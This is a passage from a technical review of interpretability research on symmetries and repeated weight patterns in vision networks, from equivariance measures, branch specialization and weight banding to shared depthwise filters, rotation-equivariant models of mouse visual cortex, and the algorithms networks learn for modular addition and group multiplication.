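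CKA has the opposite weakness of missing some real errors. When the researchers thinned out a map of activations, aliasing raised the true equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA barely changed, from 0.9994 to 0.9995. CKA therefore can't be used to confirm or refute Gruver and colleagues' explanation of what causes equivariance errors.

### Several meanings of "invariant"

A single network can be both more and less invariant than another, depending on where and how researchers measure it. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, demonstrated this with a family of measures of the form

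E(f, G) = average over x and g of m( f(gx), g f(x) ),

where m is a measure of distance. To measure invariance, they replaced g f(x) with the average of f(gx) over all the transformations. They applied this to the layer just before the classifier and to the final probabilities. For the layer before the classifier, they also divided by the typical distance between different images. Without this step, multiplying all the activations by ten and dividing the next weights by ten would make the network look ten times less invariant, although its function would be the same.

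On several sets of images, untrained networks had the least invariant features but the most invariant predictions, ahead of networks with built-in rotational symmetry. Their predictions barely change under rotation because an untrained network gives nearly the same answer for every image. Networks with built-in symmetry had more invariant features than ordinary networks trained on rotated digits when compared by ordinary distance, but less invariant features when compared by cosine similarity.

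Kvinge and colleagues also compared each channel of the ordinary networks with its own rotated map. After a small change at the start of training, no layer became more equivariant, although both kinds of network reached over 98% accuracy. They concluded that invariance arises mainly in the final layers. That conclusion holds for the action they assumed, but a family of channels that are rotated copies of one another would fail this test, because rotating the input makes each channel's map match the rotated map of another channel in the family.

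An appendix to *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* tests whether AlexNet's filters contain rotated copies of one another. For randomly chosen slices of the filters, the researchers measured the distance to the closest match among quarter turns of other slices. This distance was zero for a network with built-in symmetry. For AlexNets trained on digits, it stayed well above zero and didn't fall during training, even with rotated training images. This is evidence against exact copies, but the researchers call it preliminary. They averaged the distance over all the convolutional layers, which could hide approximate copies in one or two of them.

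The same appendix gives another example, besides Bökman and Kahl's, of a symmetric function whose parts seem to lack the symmetry. Its first step turns (x, y) into (2x, y), and its second turns (a, b) into (a + 2b)/4. The result is (x + y)/2, which swapping x and y doesn't change. The swap doesn't simply exchange the first step's outputs, but it does change them by a fixed rule, from (a, b) to (2b, a/2). The two outputs are copies of each other at different scales, and a measure that assumes the wrong action, such as a plain swap, would miss this. Bruintjes and colleagues' correlation ignores scale, so it would match them.

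### Predictable layers without readable copies

To simplify interpretation, equivariance must let researchers study one feature and reuse what they learn for others. A layer can transform predictably without making this possible. In the extreme case, Schlesinger and colleagues found that raw pixels had a CKA of exactly 1 under quarter turns, even though pixels contain no curve detectors.

Mixing can also hide a perfect family. Take four curve detectors at steps of 90 degrees, with activations h₁ to h₄, and replace them with four neurons that compute

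- z₁ = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)/2
- z₂ = (h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)/2
- z₃ = (h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄)/2
- z₄ = (h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄)/2.

A quarter turn of the image changes (z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄) into (z₁, z₃, −z₂, −z₄). A fitted linear map would predict this change exactly, and CKA would be 1. But a curve at any of the four orientations activates all four neurons at 0.5 or −0.5, so no neuron detects a single orientation. Channel matching would find exact partners for only z₁ and z₂. To recover the curve template, a researcher would first have to undo the mixing, which is one reason later work fits linear maps inside sparse autoencoders. As explained earlier, an exactly symmetric layer can't mix its features like this after a ReLU, but Lenc and Vedaldi measured activations before the ReLU.

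A layer without copies may still have a simple description. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, changed the hue of coloured shapes step by step around the colour wheel and recorded the activations of trained vision networks. The activations traced a closed loop. Waves with one or two cycles per trip around the wheel accounted for 84–88% of the loop's variation, and their directions were nearly the same for different shapes. One description of hue therefore covers many shapes, even if no neuron represents a particular hue. Training is not the main source of this regularity, since in one comparison the corresponding share was 97.6% for an untrained network and 86.8% for a trained one.

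Sun also found that a random rotation of the activations could score higher on a geometric test than a correctly fitted map, even though it ruined the later layers' output. A good fit therefore needs a check like Lenc and Vedaldi's, which runs the rest of the network on the transformed activations.

A low score can be just as misleading, because most measures average over a whole layer, so even the layer's most useful family of neurons may hardly affect the score. The ten curve detectors, for example, make up only about 2% of their layer. If they matched one another perfectly and scored 1, while every other neuron scored 0.3, the layer's average would be about 0.31.

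## Other repeated patterns in vision-model weights

Vision networks also contain repeated patterns unrelated to rotating, mirroring or recolouring an image. Similar features can gather in one part of a layer, all the neurons in a layer can share one spatial layout, or thousands of grids of weights can each take one of a few shapes. These patterns also save researchers work, though usually less than symmetries do.

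### Branch specialization

Some networks split a layer into branches, groups of neurons that work in parallel and can't exchange information until the branches rejoin. Most layers of InceptionV1 have four branches. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that neurons with related features tend to gather in the same branch. In the fifth layer, the branch that uses five by five grids has 96 of the 480 neurons but contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related features, including curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. In the previous layer, the five by five branch has 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine that distinguish colour from black and white.

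If neurons fell into branches at random, each curve-related neuron would have a one in five chance of landing in the five by five branch. The chance of all 30 landing there would be about (1/5)³⁰, or 1 in 10²¹, so random scatter is not a serious explanation. Grid size may contribute, since the branch has larger grids than its neighbours and perhaps curves need them, but it can't be the whole reason. According to Voss and colleagues, the two layers contain fairly similar features at the same scale, yet the five by five branch has colour but no curves in one layer, and curves but no colour in the next.

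The earliest known case is AlexNet, whose designers split its first layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. One branch learned black-and-white edge detectors and the other learned colour detectors. The same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the first layers of other architectures, or train on scenes instead of ImageNet.

To find out whether branches create this division or only reveal it, Voss and colleagues examined networks without branches in their first two layers. They took the absolute values of the weights between these layers and applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the main ways in which neurons differ in what they connect to. The largest difference was between colour and black and white, and the second appeared to be spatial frequency. This suggested that a network with more branches would also divide its features by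 frequency. They trained a small network whose first layer had four branches, and these specialised in

- high-frequency black and white
- medium-frequency, mostly black and white
- medium-frequency colour
- low-frequency colour.

That is good evidence that the division exists without branches, at least in the first layers. It is less clear why the division lines up with the branches when they are present. Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the second half of a branch comes to rely on features from the first half, and this reliance leads the first half to produce more of them. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) later proposed an explanation of how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, produces the effect.

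Branch specialization is harder to see elsewhere. The later layers of AlexNet seem to have dozens of small clusters instead of one clean split, and Voss and colleagues found it hard to be confident that these weren't noise. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports examples in the five layers of InceptionV1 that follow the curve detectors, which suggests that superposition had hidden some of the structure there.

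Branch specialization mainly reduces the number of neurons researchers have to search. Someone looking for more curve features in the fifth layer can start with 96 neurons instead of 480, as Gorton did. But the branch doesn't provide a template for the connections inside it, so researchers still have to explain each one separately.

### Weight banding

*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern that covers a whole layer. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the weights form horizontal stripes. The weights vary with an input's vertical position in the neuron's window, but hardly at all with its horizontal position. The stripes were so uniform that the researchers first thought they were a bug.

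If the bands in a five by five grid were perfect, each weight would depend only on its row, so five numbers would describe all 25 weights. Some real bands are a little heavier in the middle. A researcher who studied one neuron alone might think its vertical layout revealed something about the object it detects. Knowing that most of its neighbours have a similar layout prevents this mistake.

Networks with bands usually end in global average pooling, which replaces each activation map with its average and so discards position. Petrov and colleagues proposed that the bands preserve some information about vertical arrangement before the pooling removes it. They tested this by changing a simplified network one feature at a time:

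| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate all the images by 90 degrees | The bands become vertical |
| Remove the pooling | The bands disappear |
| Pool along rows only, so that vertical position survives | The bands disappear from the last layer, but the layer before it has clear ones |

The first result shows that the direction of the bands comes from the photographs, in which up and down differ more than left and right do. The second supports the proposed role of pooling, although removing the pooling also gave the final classifier 49 times as many weights and made the network overfit. The third surprised the researchers, because a network should not need bands in any layer if vertical position survives the pooling.

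Petrov and colleagues repeated the first two changes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotation turned the bands in all three models, but removing the pooling eliminated them only in InceptionV1 and ResNet50. Pooling is therefore probably a cause of banding, but not the only one.

Banding also limits how much researchers can use rotational symmetry to interpret these layers. The last layer has horizontal bands but no matching vertical ones, so its weights can't form complete rotation families.

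### Surveys of filters

Other researchers have looked for repeated shapes in the grids of weights themselves, usually called filters. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected 1.46 billion three by three filters from 647 trained networks, which covered 11 tasks and 71 datasets. They used principal component analysis, which expresses every filter as a weighted sum of a few basic patterns and gives the share of the variation, aᵢ, that each pattern accounts for. A three by three filter needs at most nine patterns. To measure how evenly a layer uses them, they calculated the entropy

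H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log₁₀ aᵢ.

H ranges from 0, when one pattern accounts for everything, to 0.95, when all nine patterns matter equally. Random filters in a large layer score close to 0.95. The trained layers averaged 0.69, equivalent to about five equally important patterns. The average fell from 0.75 in early layers (between five and six patterns) to 0.5 in late ones (about three).

Low entropy sometimes only reflects spare capacity. When Gavrikov and Keuper trained large networks on small, simple images, the deep layers had an entropy close to 0 because their filters were scaled copies of one another, and many filters were nearly zero. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had more varied filters. Researchers can skip filters that do nothing, but the similarity between those filters isn't a motif.

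The survey also found that filters differ little between tasks or kinds of image, partly because many networks for other tasks contain a network built for classification. The comparison treats each of the nine basic patterns separately, so two networks could match on all of them and still combine them into different filters. The main experiments didn't replace any filters to see which ones mattered.

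The clearest repetition occurs in depthwise separable networks, a kind of convolutional network that uses fewer weights and less computation. An ordinary convolution has a separate filter for every pair of input and output channels. A depthwise convolution has only one filter per channel, and a pointwise convolution then mixes the channels using a single weight for each input-output pair. This separates the spatial patterns, which are in the depthwise filters, from the connections between features, which are in the pointwise weights.

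In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) analysed over a million 5×5 depthwise filters and another million 7×7 ones from 100 trained networks. They trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and reconstruct it. Varying that number showed how one shape changes into the next, and they labelled ten common patterns by eye in the larger filters. Most resemble a difference of Gaussians (a bright centre with a dark surround) or the slopes and curvatures of that shape. Others look like a cross.

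These ten patterns are themselves partly related by symmetry. Five are the other five with the signs reversed, and the horizontal-slope pattern is the vertical-slope pattern rotated by a quarter turn. Ignoring sign changes and quarter turns leaves four shapes: centre-surround, cross, slope and curvature.

The share of filters that fitted a pattern varied between architectures:

| Architecture | Filter size | Share that fitted |
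|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 7 × 7 | 82–98% |
| ConvNeXt | 7 × 7 | 87–95% |
| HorNet | 7 × 7 | 69–81% |
| MogaNet | 7 × 7 | 55–84% |
| ConvMixer | 7 × 7 | 57–58% |
| MobileNetV3 | 5 × 5 | 78–87% |
| EfficientNet | 5 × 5 | 50–78% |

*Unveiling the Unseen* concludes that more accurate models generally have a larger share of filters that fit, but the reverse is true within some architectures. Among ConvNeXt V2 networks trained only on the standard ImageNet data, the share falls from 97% in the "tiny" version to 82% in the "huge" one, which is more accurate. One layer of the smallest HorNet had almost no recognisable filters, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

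The test was also fairly loose, since a 7×7 filter counted as a match if its cosine similarity to a reconstructed pattern was above 0.7. After the average weight is subtracted from each weight, the best-scaled pattern accounts for at least 0.7² = 49% of the sum of the filter's squared weights, leaving up to 51% unexplained. Experiments would have to test whether the network needs that remainder.

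Ordinary convolutional filters showed no such shapes beyond the early layers, but they may have a different regularity. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) reports that the slices of one filter, one for each input channel, are often scaled versions of a single "blueprint". If the scaling were exact, a three-by-three filter with 256 input channels could be described by nine numbers for the blueprint and 256 for the scales, instead of 2,304 weights. The blueprint may differ from one neuron to the next, so this simplifies individual neurons but doesn't group them into families.

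### Replacing and freezing filters

Removing the residual is a direct way to test whether it matters. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network with its closest approximation of the form ap + b, where p is a standard pattern and a and b are numbers chosen for each filter. They began with 50 patterns, spaced evenly along the autoencoder's range. They then repeatedly removed the pattern whose loss did the least harm to the smallest ConvNeXt V2 network in the table below, and refined the remaining patterns in a second search. Accuracy dropped sharply when fewer than about eight remained.

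| | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trained filters | 6,624 | 49,632 | 11,488 |
| Original accuracy | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced patterns | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 evenly spaced patterns | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 selected patterns | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random patterns | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The researchers did not train these networks any further after the replacement. The same eight patterns also worked in HorNet, which was not used to find them. Removing the residual lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points, so it contributes something, but the networks kept most of their ability without it. Networks trained from scratch with only these eight filters, kept frozen, exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

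*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) gave a simple mathematical description of the patterns as a Gaussian blur followed by differences between neighbouring points. In a reduced version of ConvNeXt, eight filters calculated this way gave almost the same accuracy as filters learned from scratch.

Reducing 49,632 filters to eight patterns greatly simplifies the spatial patterns in ConvNeXt V2 Huge, but these filters hold less than 0.4% of the network's parameters. They have 49 weights each, or about 2.4 million in total, out of 660 million parameters. Most of the other parameters are in the layers that mix channels, which determine which features each spatial pattern combines.

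Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, tested whether filters depend on the images a network learned from. They divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects and trained a small ConvNeXt on the man-made half. They then copied its depthwise filters into a new network, froze them, and trained everything else on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that had learned its own filters. Repeating the filters from only the first three layers through the whole network also gave 86.9%, and shuffling the filters among layers gave 86.2%.

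Filters also transferred between different datasets and architectures. A ConvNeXt trained on photographs of pets reached 52.4% accuracy with frozen filters from an earlier network trained on the same photographs, and 55.5% with filters from a HorNet trained on food. The size of the source dataset mattered more than its subject. For example, filters from the small pet dataset lowered accuracy on food by about nine points. This dependence on size qualifies the hypothesis that networks converge on the same filters regardless of their training data.

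Pointwise weights transferred badly. Even when they came from a network trained on the same food photographs, freezing them reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 63.6%. The researchers caution that this drop may reflect the difficulty of training around frozen weights, so it doesn't prove that pointwise weights are specialised. Still, pointwise weights make up most of the network's parameters and have yet to show comparable regularity.

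The transfer experiments lack an important comparison with a network that has frozen random filters. The pointwise weights could have adapted to work reasonably well with almost any varied set of filters. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the accuracy came from the shapes of the trained filters.

### Comparing patterns with chance

The replacement experiment included random filters, but they were a weak baseline. Trained filters tend to vary smoothly from one weight to the next and random grids don't, so many smooth patterns would approximate trained filters better than random grids do. The ten evenly spaced patterns are a fairer comparison because they came from the same autoencoder. They failed in ConvNeXt V2, which shows that the choice of patterns mattered a lot there. It mattered less in HorNet, where the evenly spaced patterns still reached 66.3%.

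Smoothness can also make a grouping look more impressive than it is. A seven by seven filter has 48 free dimensions once its average is subtracted, so a random filter's cosine similarity to any given pattern is typically about 1/√48, or 0.14, far below the threshold of 0.7. But smooth filters occupy fewer dimensions. If they occupied only three, every such filter would have a similarity of at least 0.7 to one of ten well-spaced patterns, and a survey would classify 100% of them whatever the network had learned. The real number is surely higher than three, but a fair baseline would still use random filters as smooth as the trained ones.

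*Unveiling the Unseen* doesn't make this comparison, but it has other evidence that training matters. The patterns emerged gradually as a ConvMixer network trained on ImageNet. The same network didn't develop clear patterns when trained on only ten ImageNet classes or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, so the architecture alone is not enough to produce them.

Biologists had a similar dispute over network motifs. The randomised networks of Milo and colleagues preserved the number of connections entering and leaving each node but were otherwise random. In a 2004 reply, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected that this baseline left out ordinary constraints on real networks. Nerve cells, for example, are more likely to connect to cells nearby. If X connects to both Y and Z, then Y and Z are probably close together, so a connection between them, which would complete a feedforward loop,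 is more likely. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues showed that artificial networks built with simple wiring rules like this also produced "motifs" under the statistical test, although nothing had selected those patterns for their function.

The odds against chance in branch specialization have the same weakness. They are calculated as if any neuron could have been in any branch, which ignores the different grid sizes. Even longer odds wouldn't help, because the objection is to the baseline used to calculate them.

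Researchers can compare a trained network with the same architecture before training, a baseline that biologists lack. This comparison has already changed how they interpret some results, such as Sun's loop of hues, which also appeared in an untrained network. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as high on automated measures of interpretability as those from trained models. A random network preserves some of the structure of its input, which an autoencoder can recover even though the network has learned nothing.

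A family of autoencoder features could arise in the same way. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so finding features for several angles isn't enough to show that training created an equivariant circuit. The evidence for InceptionV1's curve detectors is stronger because it also includes their rotated weights, a pattern that random weights would not show.

### Why structure does not determine function

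A motif can occur much more often than expected by chance and still not have one function. Ingram and colleagues argued this in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function* (2006). They simulated the bi-fan, a common pattern in which two genes each control the same two other genes. The same wiring behaved very differently, sometimes in opposite ways, depending on the reaction rates and how the two signals were combined. They concluded that a diagram of connections reveals little about function without these details.

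Neurons with the same wiring diagram can detect different things, depending on their weights and thresholds. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, that are each either 0 or 1. With weights of 1 and 1, it detects "A or B" if it fires above 0.5, and "A and B" if it fires above 1.5. With weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5, it detects "A without B".

The objection is less serious for artificial networks because researchers know every weight and threshold exactly. The objection also explains why a motif in these networks has to include the signs and sizes of the weights. Nearly every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so the pattern of connections alone would look the same almost everywhere.

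What a filter detects depends on its input as well as its weights. A filter with a positive centre and a negative surround detects a bright spot when applied to a map of brightness, but an isolated patch of fur when applied to the output of a fur detector. Shuffling filters among layers may have reduced the ConvNeXt network's accuracy so little because the same spatial operations are useful at every depth, and training could adjust the pointwise weights to provide suitable inputs. A researcher who recognises the filter knows how it compares the centre of its window with the surroundings, but still has to trace the pointwise weights to find out which feature it is comparing.

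## Experiments on networks whose symmetry is known in advance

Researchers who interpret a network such as InceptionV1 can gather evidence that fifteen neurons form a rotation family, but they cannot look up whether the grouping is right. Some experiments reduce this problem by fixing the symmetry beforehand. A designer can force a vision network to contain rotated copies of its features, then check whether those features match the ones in ordinary networks. A researcher can also train an ordinary network on a task that is itself a group, such as adding hours on a clock. Because every symmetry of such a task is known, the researcher can work out what a correct solution might look like inside the network and compare it with the trained weights.

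### Building rotation into an image classifier

Designers have built in symmetries that networks were already learning. A fully connected network trained on images learns many copies of the Gabor filter, a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. The copies differ in position, orientation and scale. Convolutional networks build in the shifted copies, but their first layers still learn rotated, rescaled and recoloured ones, as Olah and colleagues point out. In 2011, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio built a model that produces all its filters by shifting, rotating and scaling a single Gabor filter.

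Olah and colleagues trained a rough imitation of InceptionV1 on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons into families of 16 rotated copies, 22.5 degrees apart, and made the other half invariant to rotation. The new network learned a family of curve detectors in its fifth layer, the same layer where InceptionV1 has them. It also learned counterparts to three more of InceptionV1's large families: boundary detectors, detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction, and "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out.

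Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. They had worried that they might be fooling themselves, which is a risk for anyone who sorts neurons by eye. The new architecture guaranteed 16 copies of whatever each family detected, but didn't determine what each family would detect. If the curve family had existed only in the researchers' classification, there would have been no reason to expect a new network to use one of its families for curves.

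The experiment is better evidence for the features than for the symmetry, which the researchers built into the network. They matched the families by eye and didn't report how many of InceptionV1's families failed to reappear. Because they made no effort to tune the network, its accuracy on test images was "abysmal", in their word, though they gave no figure. A well-tuned version might have learned somewhat different features.

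A fixed family size also suits some features badly. A line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, so 16 rotated copies of a line detector include only eight different ones, each appearing twice.

### Sorting neurons in the mouse visual cortex

Neuroscientists have used networks with built-in rotational symmetry to study real neurons. In the mouse retina, they can sort the cells that send signals to the brain into 30 to 50 types and study each type instead of each cell. Nobody knows whether the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process vision, has similar types. Its neurons respond most strongly to different orientations, and two neurons that detect the same pattern at different angles look unrelated until the angle is corrected for.

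In *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018), Ecker, Sinz and colleagues recorded 6,005 neurons in one mouse while it looked at photographs, then trained a network to predict the responses. The network learned 16 features and calculated each at eight orientations, 45 degrees apart, which gave 128 activation maps. Its filters were combinations of smooth mathematical functions that can be rotated by any angle, which reduces the error the square pixel grid introduces when a filter is rotated. The final step predicted each neuron's response from a weighted mixture of the 128 maps at one position in the image, with the position and weights fitted separately for each neuron.

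The weights in this mixture describe what the neuron responds to. To remove orientation, Ecker and colleagues summed the squared weights over the eight orientations of each feature, leaving 16 numbers per neuron. Suppose one neuron has a weight of 0.8 on feature 3 at 45 degrees, and another has the same weight on that feature at 90 degrees. Both get 0.64 for feature 3, so they belong to the same group.

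Most neurons used between one and four features, and for 63% of them the strongest feature accounted for more than half of the total. The researchers grouped the neurons by their strongest feature and synthesised the image that would most excite each one. Within a group, these images showed similar patterns at different angles. Some were the striped patches that textbooks describe. Many others had a centre and a contrasting surround, often a crescent on one side.

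The sorting ignores angle, so the mixture of angles within each group is weak evidence that the cortex has rotation families. The model's predictions are a better test. On new photographs, they had an average correlation of 0.47 with the neurons' responses, compared with 0.42 for the best ordinary network. If neurons with different preferred orientations had little else in common, forcing them to share features should have made the predictions worse. The features also worked for neurons not used to train them, with a correlation of 0.46 when the researchers left out a fifth of the neurons and later fitted only the final step to those.

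Adding up squares discards the angle between features, which is useful information. A neuron that combines features 3 and 5 at the same orientation gets the same 16 numbers as one that combines them at right angles. *Rotation-invariant clustering of neuronal responses in primary visual cortex* developed a method for clustering neurons from this kind of model regardless of their preferred orientations. In *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations*, Ustyuzhaninov, Burg and colleagues (2022) aligned neurons by shifting all of each neuron's weights around the circle of orientations by the same amount. This removes the preferred orientation but keeps the angle between features.

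They recorded more than 45,000 neurons in seven mice and modelled up to 2,000 per mouse. After the alignment, the neurons formed a continuum with around 30 dense regions, and there was no strong evidence for separate types. Ecker and colleagues had also warned that their 16 groups were a practical convenience and that the cortex might not have distinct types.

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also synthesised one image for each of 50 clusters of neurons to excite the whole cluster, shifting and rotating the image to suit each neuron. According to the model, these images produced about 60% as much activity as the neurons' own best images. Each shared image therefore captures a good part of what the neurons in its cluster respond to, but leaves out a lot of individual variation.

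The clusters also depend on the model. In later work on the mouse visual cortex, changes to the model made the clusters more consistent across training runs, but an older design reproduced individual neurons' tuning more consistently.

### What built-in symmetry costs

Built-in symmetry reduces the number of weights to be learned, but not the amount of computation. In the second layer of Ecker and colleagues' network, each of the 16 features takes input from 128 maps, so training has to learn 16 × 128 = 2,048 filters. That is an eighth of the 16,384 filters in an ordinary layer with 128 input maps and 128 output maps. But the symmetric layer rotates each filter to eight orientations and applies all the copies, so it also applies 16,384 filters.

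Memory imposes a similar trade-off. The graphics processor that Ecker and colleagues used had room for 384 maps in the last layer. An ordinary network could use them for 384 different features, while theirs could have only 48 features, each at eight orientations. This works well when most features are useful at every angle, as in early vision, but poorly for features that usually appear upright, such as dog heads.

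With limited data, the constraint can improve accuracy as well as interpretability. The rotation-equivariant model of the mouse cortex generally needed less data than ordinary models. This advantage should shrink with more data, because an ordinary network then has more examples from which to learn the rotated copies itself.

Even a more efficient symmetric network would be a different network from the one it replaces. Understanding the symmetric network can suggest what to look for in an ordinary network, but it can't show that the ordinary network works the same way.

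### Modular addition

In small networks trained on arithmetic, the symmetry comes from the task rather than being built in. Addition modulo 12 works like a clock face, so 7 + 8 = 3. Under this addition, the numbers from 0 to 11 form the same kind of group as the ten rotations that relate the curve detectors. If either input increases by 1, the answer moves one place around the clock face, so any network that solves the task perfectly is equivariant in each input.

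Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on part of the addition table modulo 113. The transformer learned to fill in the rest, and they worked out how it computed the sums. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes the transformer's method as a "clock" algorithm. Let p be the modulus and k a whole number called the frequency, and write ω = 2πk/p. The method has three steps.

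1. Turn each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes (cos ωa, sin ωa), and b becomes (cos ωb, sin ωb).
2. Combine the two points by multiplying their coordinates:

   cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb,

   sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.

3. Give every possible answer c the score

   cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) sin ωc.

The score is highest, at 1, when c equals a + b modulo p.

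For 7 + 8 modulo 12 with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 7 is at 210 degrees, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). The formulas in step 2 give (0, 1), the point at 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The answer 3 therefore scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and the opposite answer, 9, scores −1.

A score of 0.87 is close to the right answer's score of 1, and with a modulus of 113 the neighbours score 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the gap. With k = 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so the answers 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 5 gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any wrong one. The network for modulus 113 used only five of the 56 available frequencies.

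Knowing this makes the weights much easier to describe. The network stores each of the 113 numbers as a list of 128 values, or 14,464 values in total. Five frequencies need five cosines and five sines, so ten directions in the 128-dimensional space are enough, and specifying them takes 1,280 values. The formula then gives the position of each number along those directions. The network has learned to represent numbers using the Fourier description of a symmetric family.

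The multiplication is the hardest step to explain, since a ReLU doesn't multiply, but pairs of ReLUs can approximate it. Two of them produce an absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For numbers between −1 and 1, the difference |x + y| − |x − y| roughly follows 2xy and always has the same sign. For x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, the difference is 1.0 and 2xy is 0.8. These errors are tolerable if adding the scores from different frequencies still leaves one answer with a clearly higher total than the rest.

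Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation by removing frequencies from the network's calculations. This is a stricter test than researchers can usually run on InceptionV1, because the theory predicts exactly which part of the signal matters and what form the scores take.

Even so, the symmetry of the task doesn't determine the method. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks trained on modular addition add the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates:

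(cos ωa + cos ωb, sin ωa + sin ωb) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) × (cos(ω(a + b)/2), sin(ω(a + b)/2)).

The result lies on the line at half the angle of the sum, so doubling its angle gives the answer. But the result's length depends on how far apart a and b are. If they are directly opposite each other on the circle, the two points cancel and that frequency gives no information, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

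This difference lets us tell the methods apart. In the clock method, increasing a by 1 moves all the scores one place around the circle and changes nothing else. In the pizza method, it also makes the scores stronger or weaker, so the pizza network's scores have less symmetry than the task even when all its answers are correct.

### From addition to other groups

Not every group consists of rotations around one circle. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle are three rotations and three reflections, and the order in which they are applied matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock method to any finite group in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They replaced points on a circle with matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members:

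ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

As Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, summarise the proposed method, the network first looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), then multiplies them, and finally gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = χ(abc⁻¹).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the character χ is the trace of the matrix for a given group member. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, the transformation that changes nothing, and the trace is at its maximum for these representations. In modular addition, ρ(a) is the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle ωa, and the score is twice the cosine in the clock method.

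Each symmetry of the triangle has a two-by-two matrix that rotates or reflects the plane. The identity has trace 2, the other two rotations have trace −1, and the three reflections have trace 0. The right answer therefore scores 2, two wrong answers score −1, and the other three score 0.

The smallest building blocks are called irreducible representations. They play the same role as frequencies in modular addition, and any finite group has finitely many of them. The squares of their matrix sizes add up to the number of members in the group. The triangle group has six members, and its irreducible representations are two of size one and one of size two, which gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

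Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with different designs on several groups. They concluded that all the networks used this method but learned different irreducible representations, and that which ones a particular network learned was arbitrary. They could list every possible feature from theory, but they had to inspect each network to see which ones it had. Predicting which representations a network will learn is still an unsolved problem, which Levine poses to mathematicians. It matters because two networks that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on the methods they learned.

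Levine describes a theorem by Marchetti and colleagues that gives conditions under which such structure must appear. It covers networks whose inputs are functions on a finite group and whose output stays the same when the group shifts the input. If the function the network computes determines its weights up to a simple change of basis at each neuron, then the weights of each neuron form an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear map. If the weights are also orthonormal, one can read the group's whole multiplication table from them. In principle, a researcher could then discover an unknown symmetry from the weights, although few trained networks are likely to meet such strict conditions.

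### Representations or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) disputed the matrix explanation. They studied networks with one hidden layer, trained on the groups S₅ and S₆. S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and S₆ of the 720 ways to rearrange six. In their account, the hidden neurons sort the group's members into cosets instead of multiplying matrices.

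A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, and it divides the larger group into equal-sized sets called cosets. The rearrangements in S₅ that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup with 24 members. This subgroup has five cosets, one for each place a rearrangement can send object 5.

A network can use cosets to compose permutations. Let ab mean "apply b, then a". If b sends object 5 to place 2, and a sends whatever is in place 2 to place 4, then ab sends object 5 to place 4. Let y be 1 if b makes the first move and 0 otherwise, and let x be 1 if a makes the second and 0 otherwise. A neuron that calculates ReLU(x + y − 1) fires only when both are 1. With enough neurons like this one, a network can work out where ab sends each object, which determines ab.

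This sounds quite different from multiplying matrices, but the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the weights. Write a rearrangement a as a five-by-five table P_a, with a 1 in row i and column j if a sends object j to place i, and 0 elsewhere. These tables are a representation of S₅. Their product has the entries

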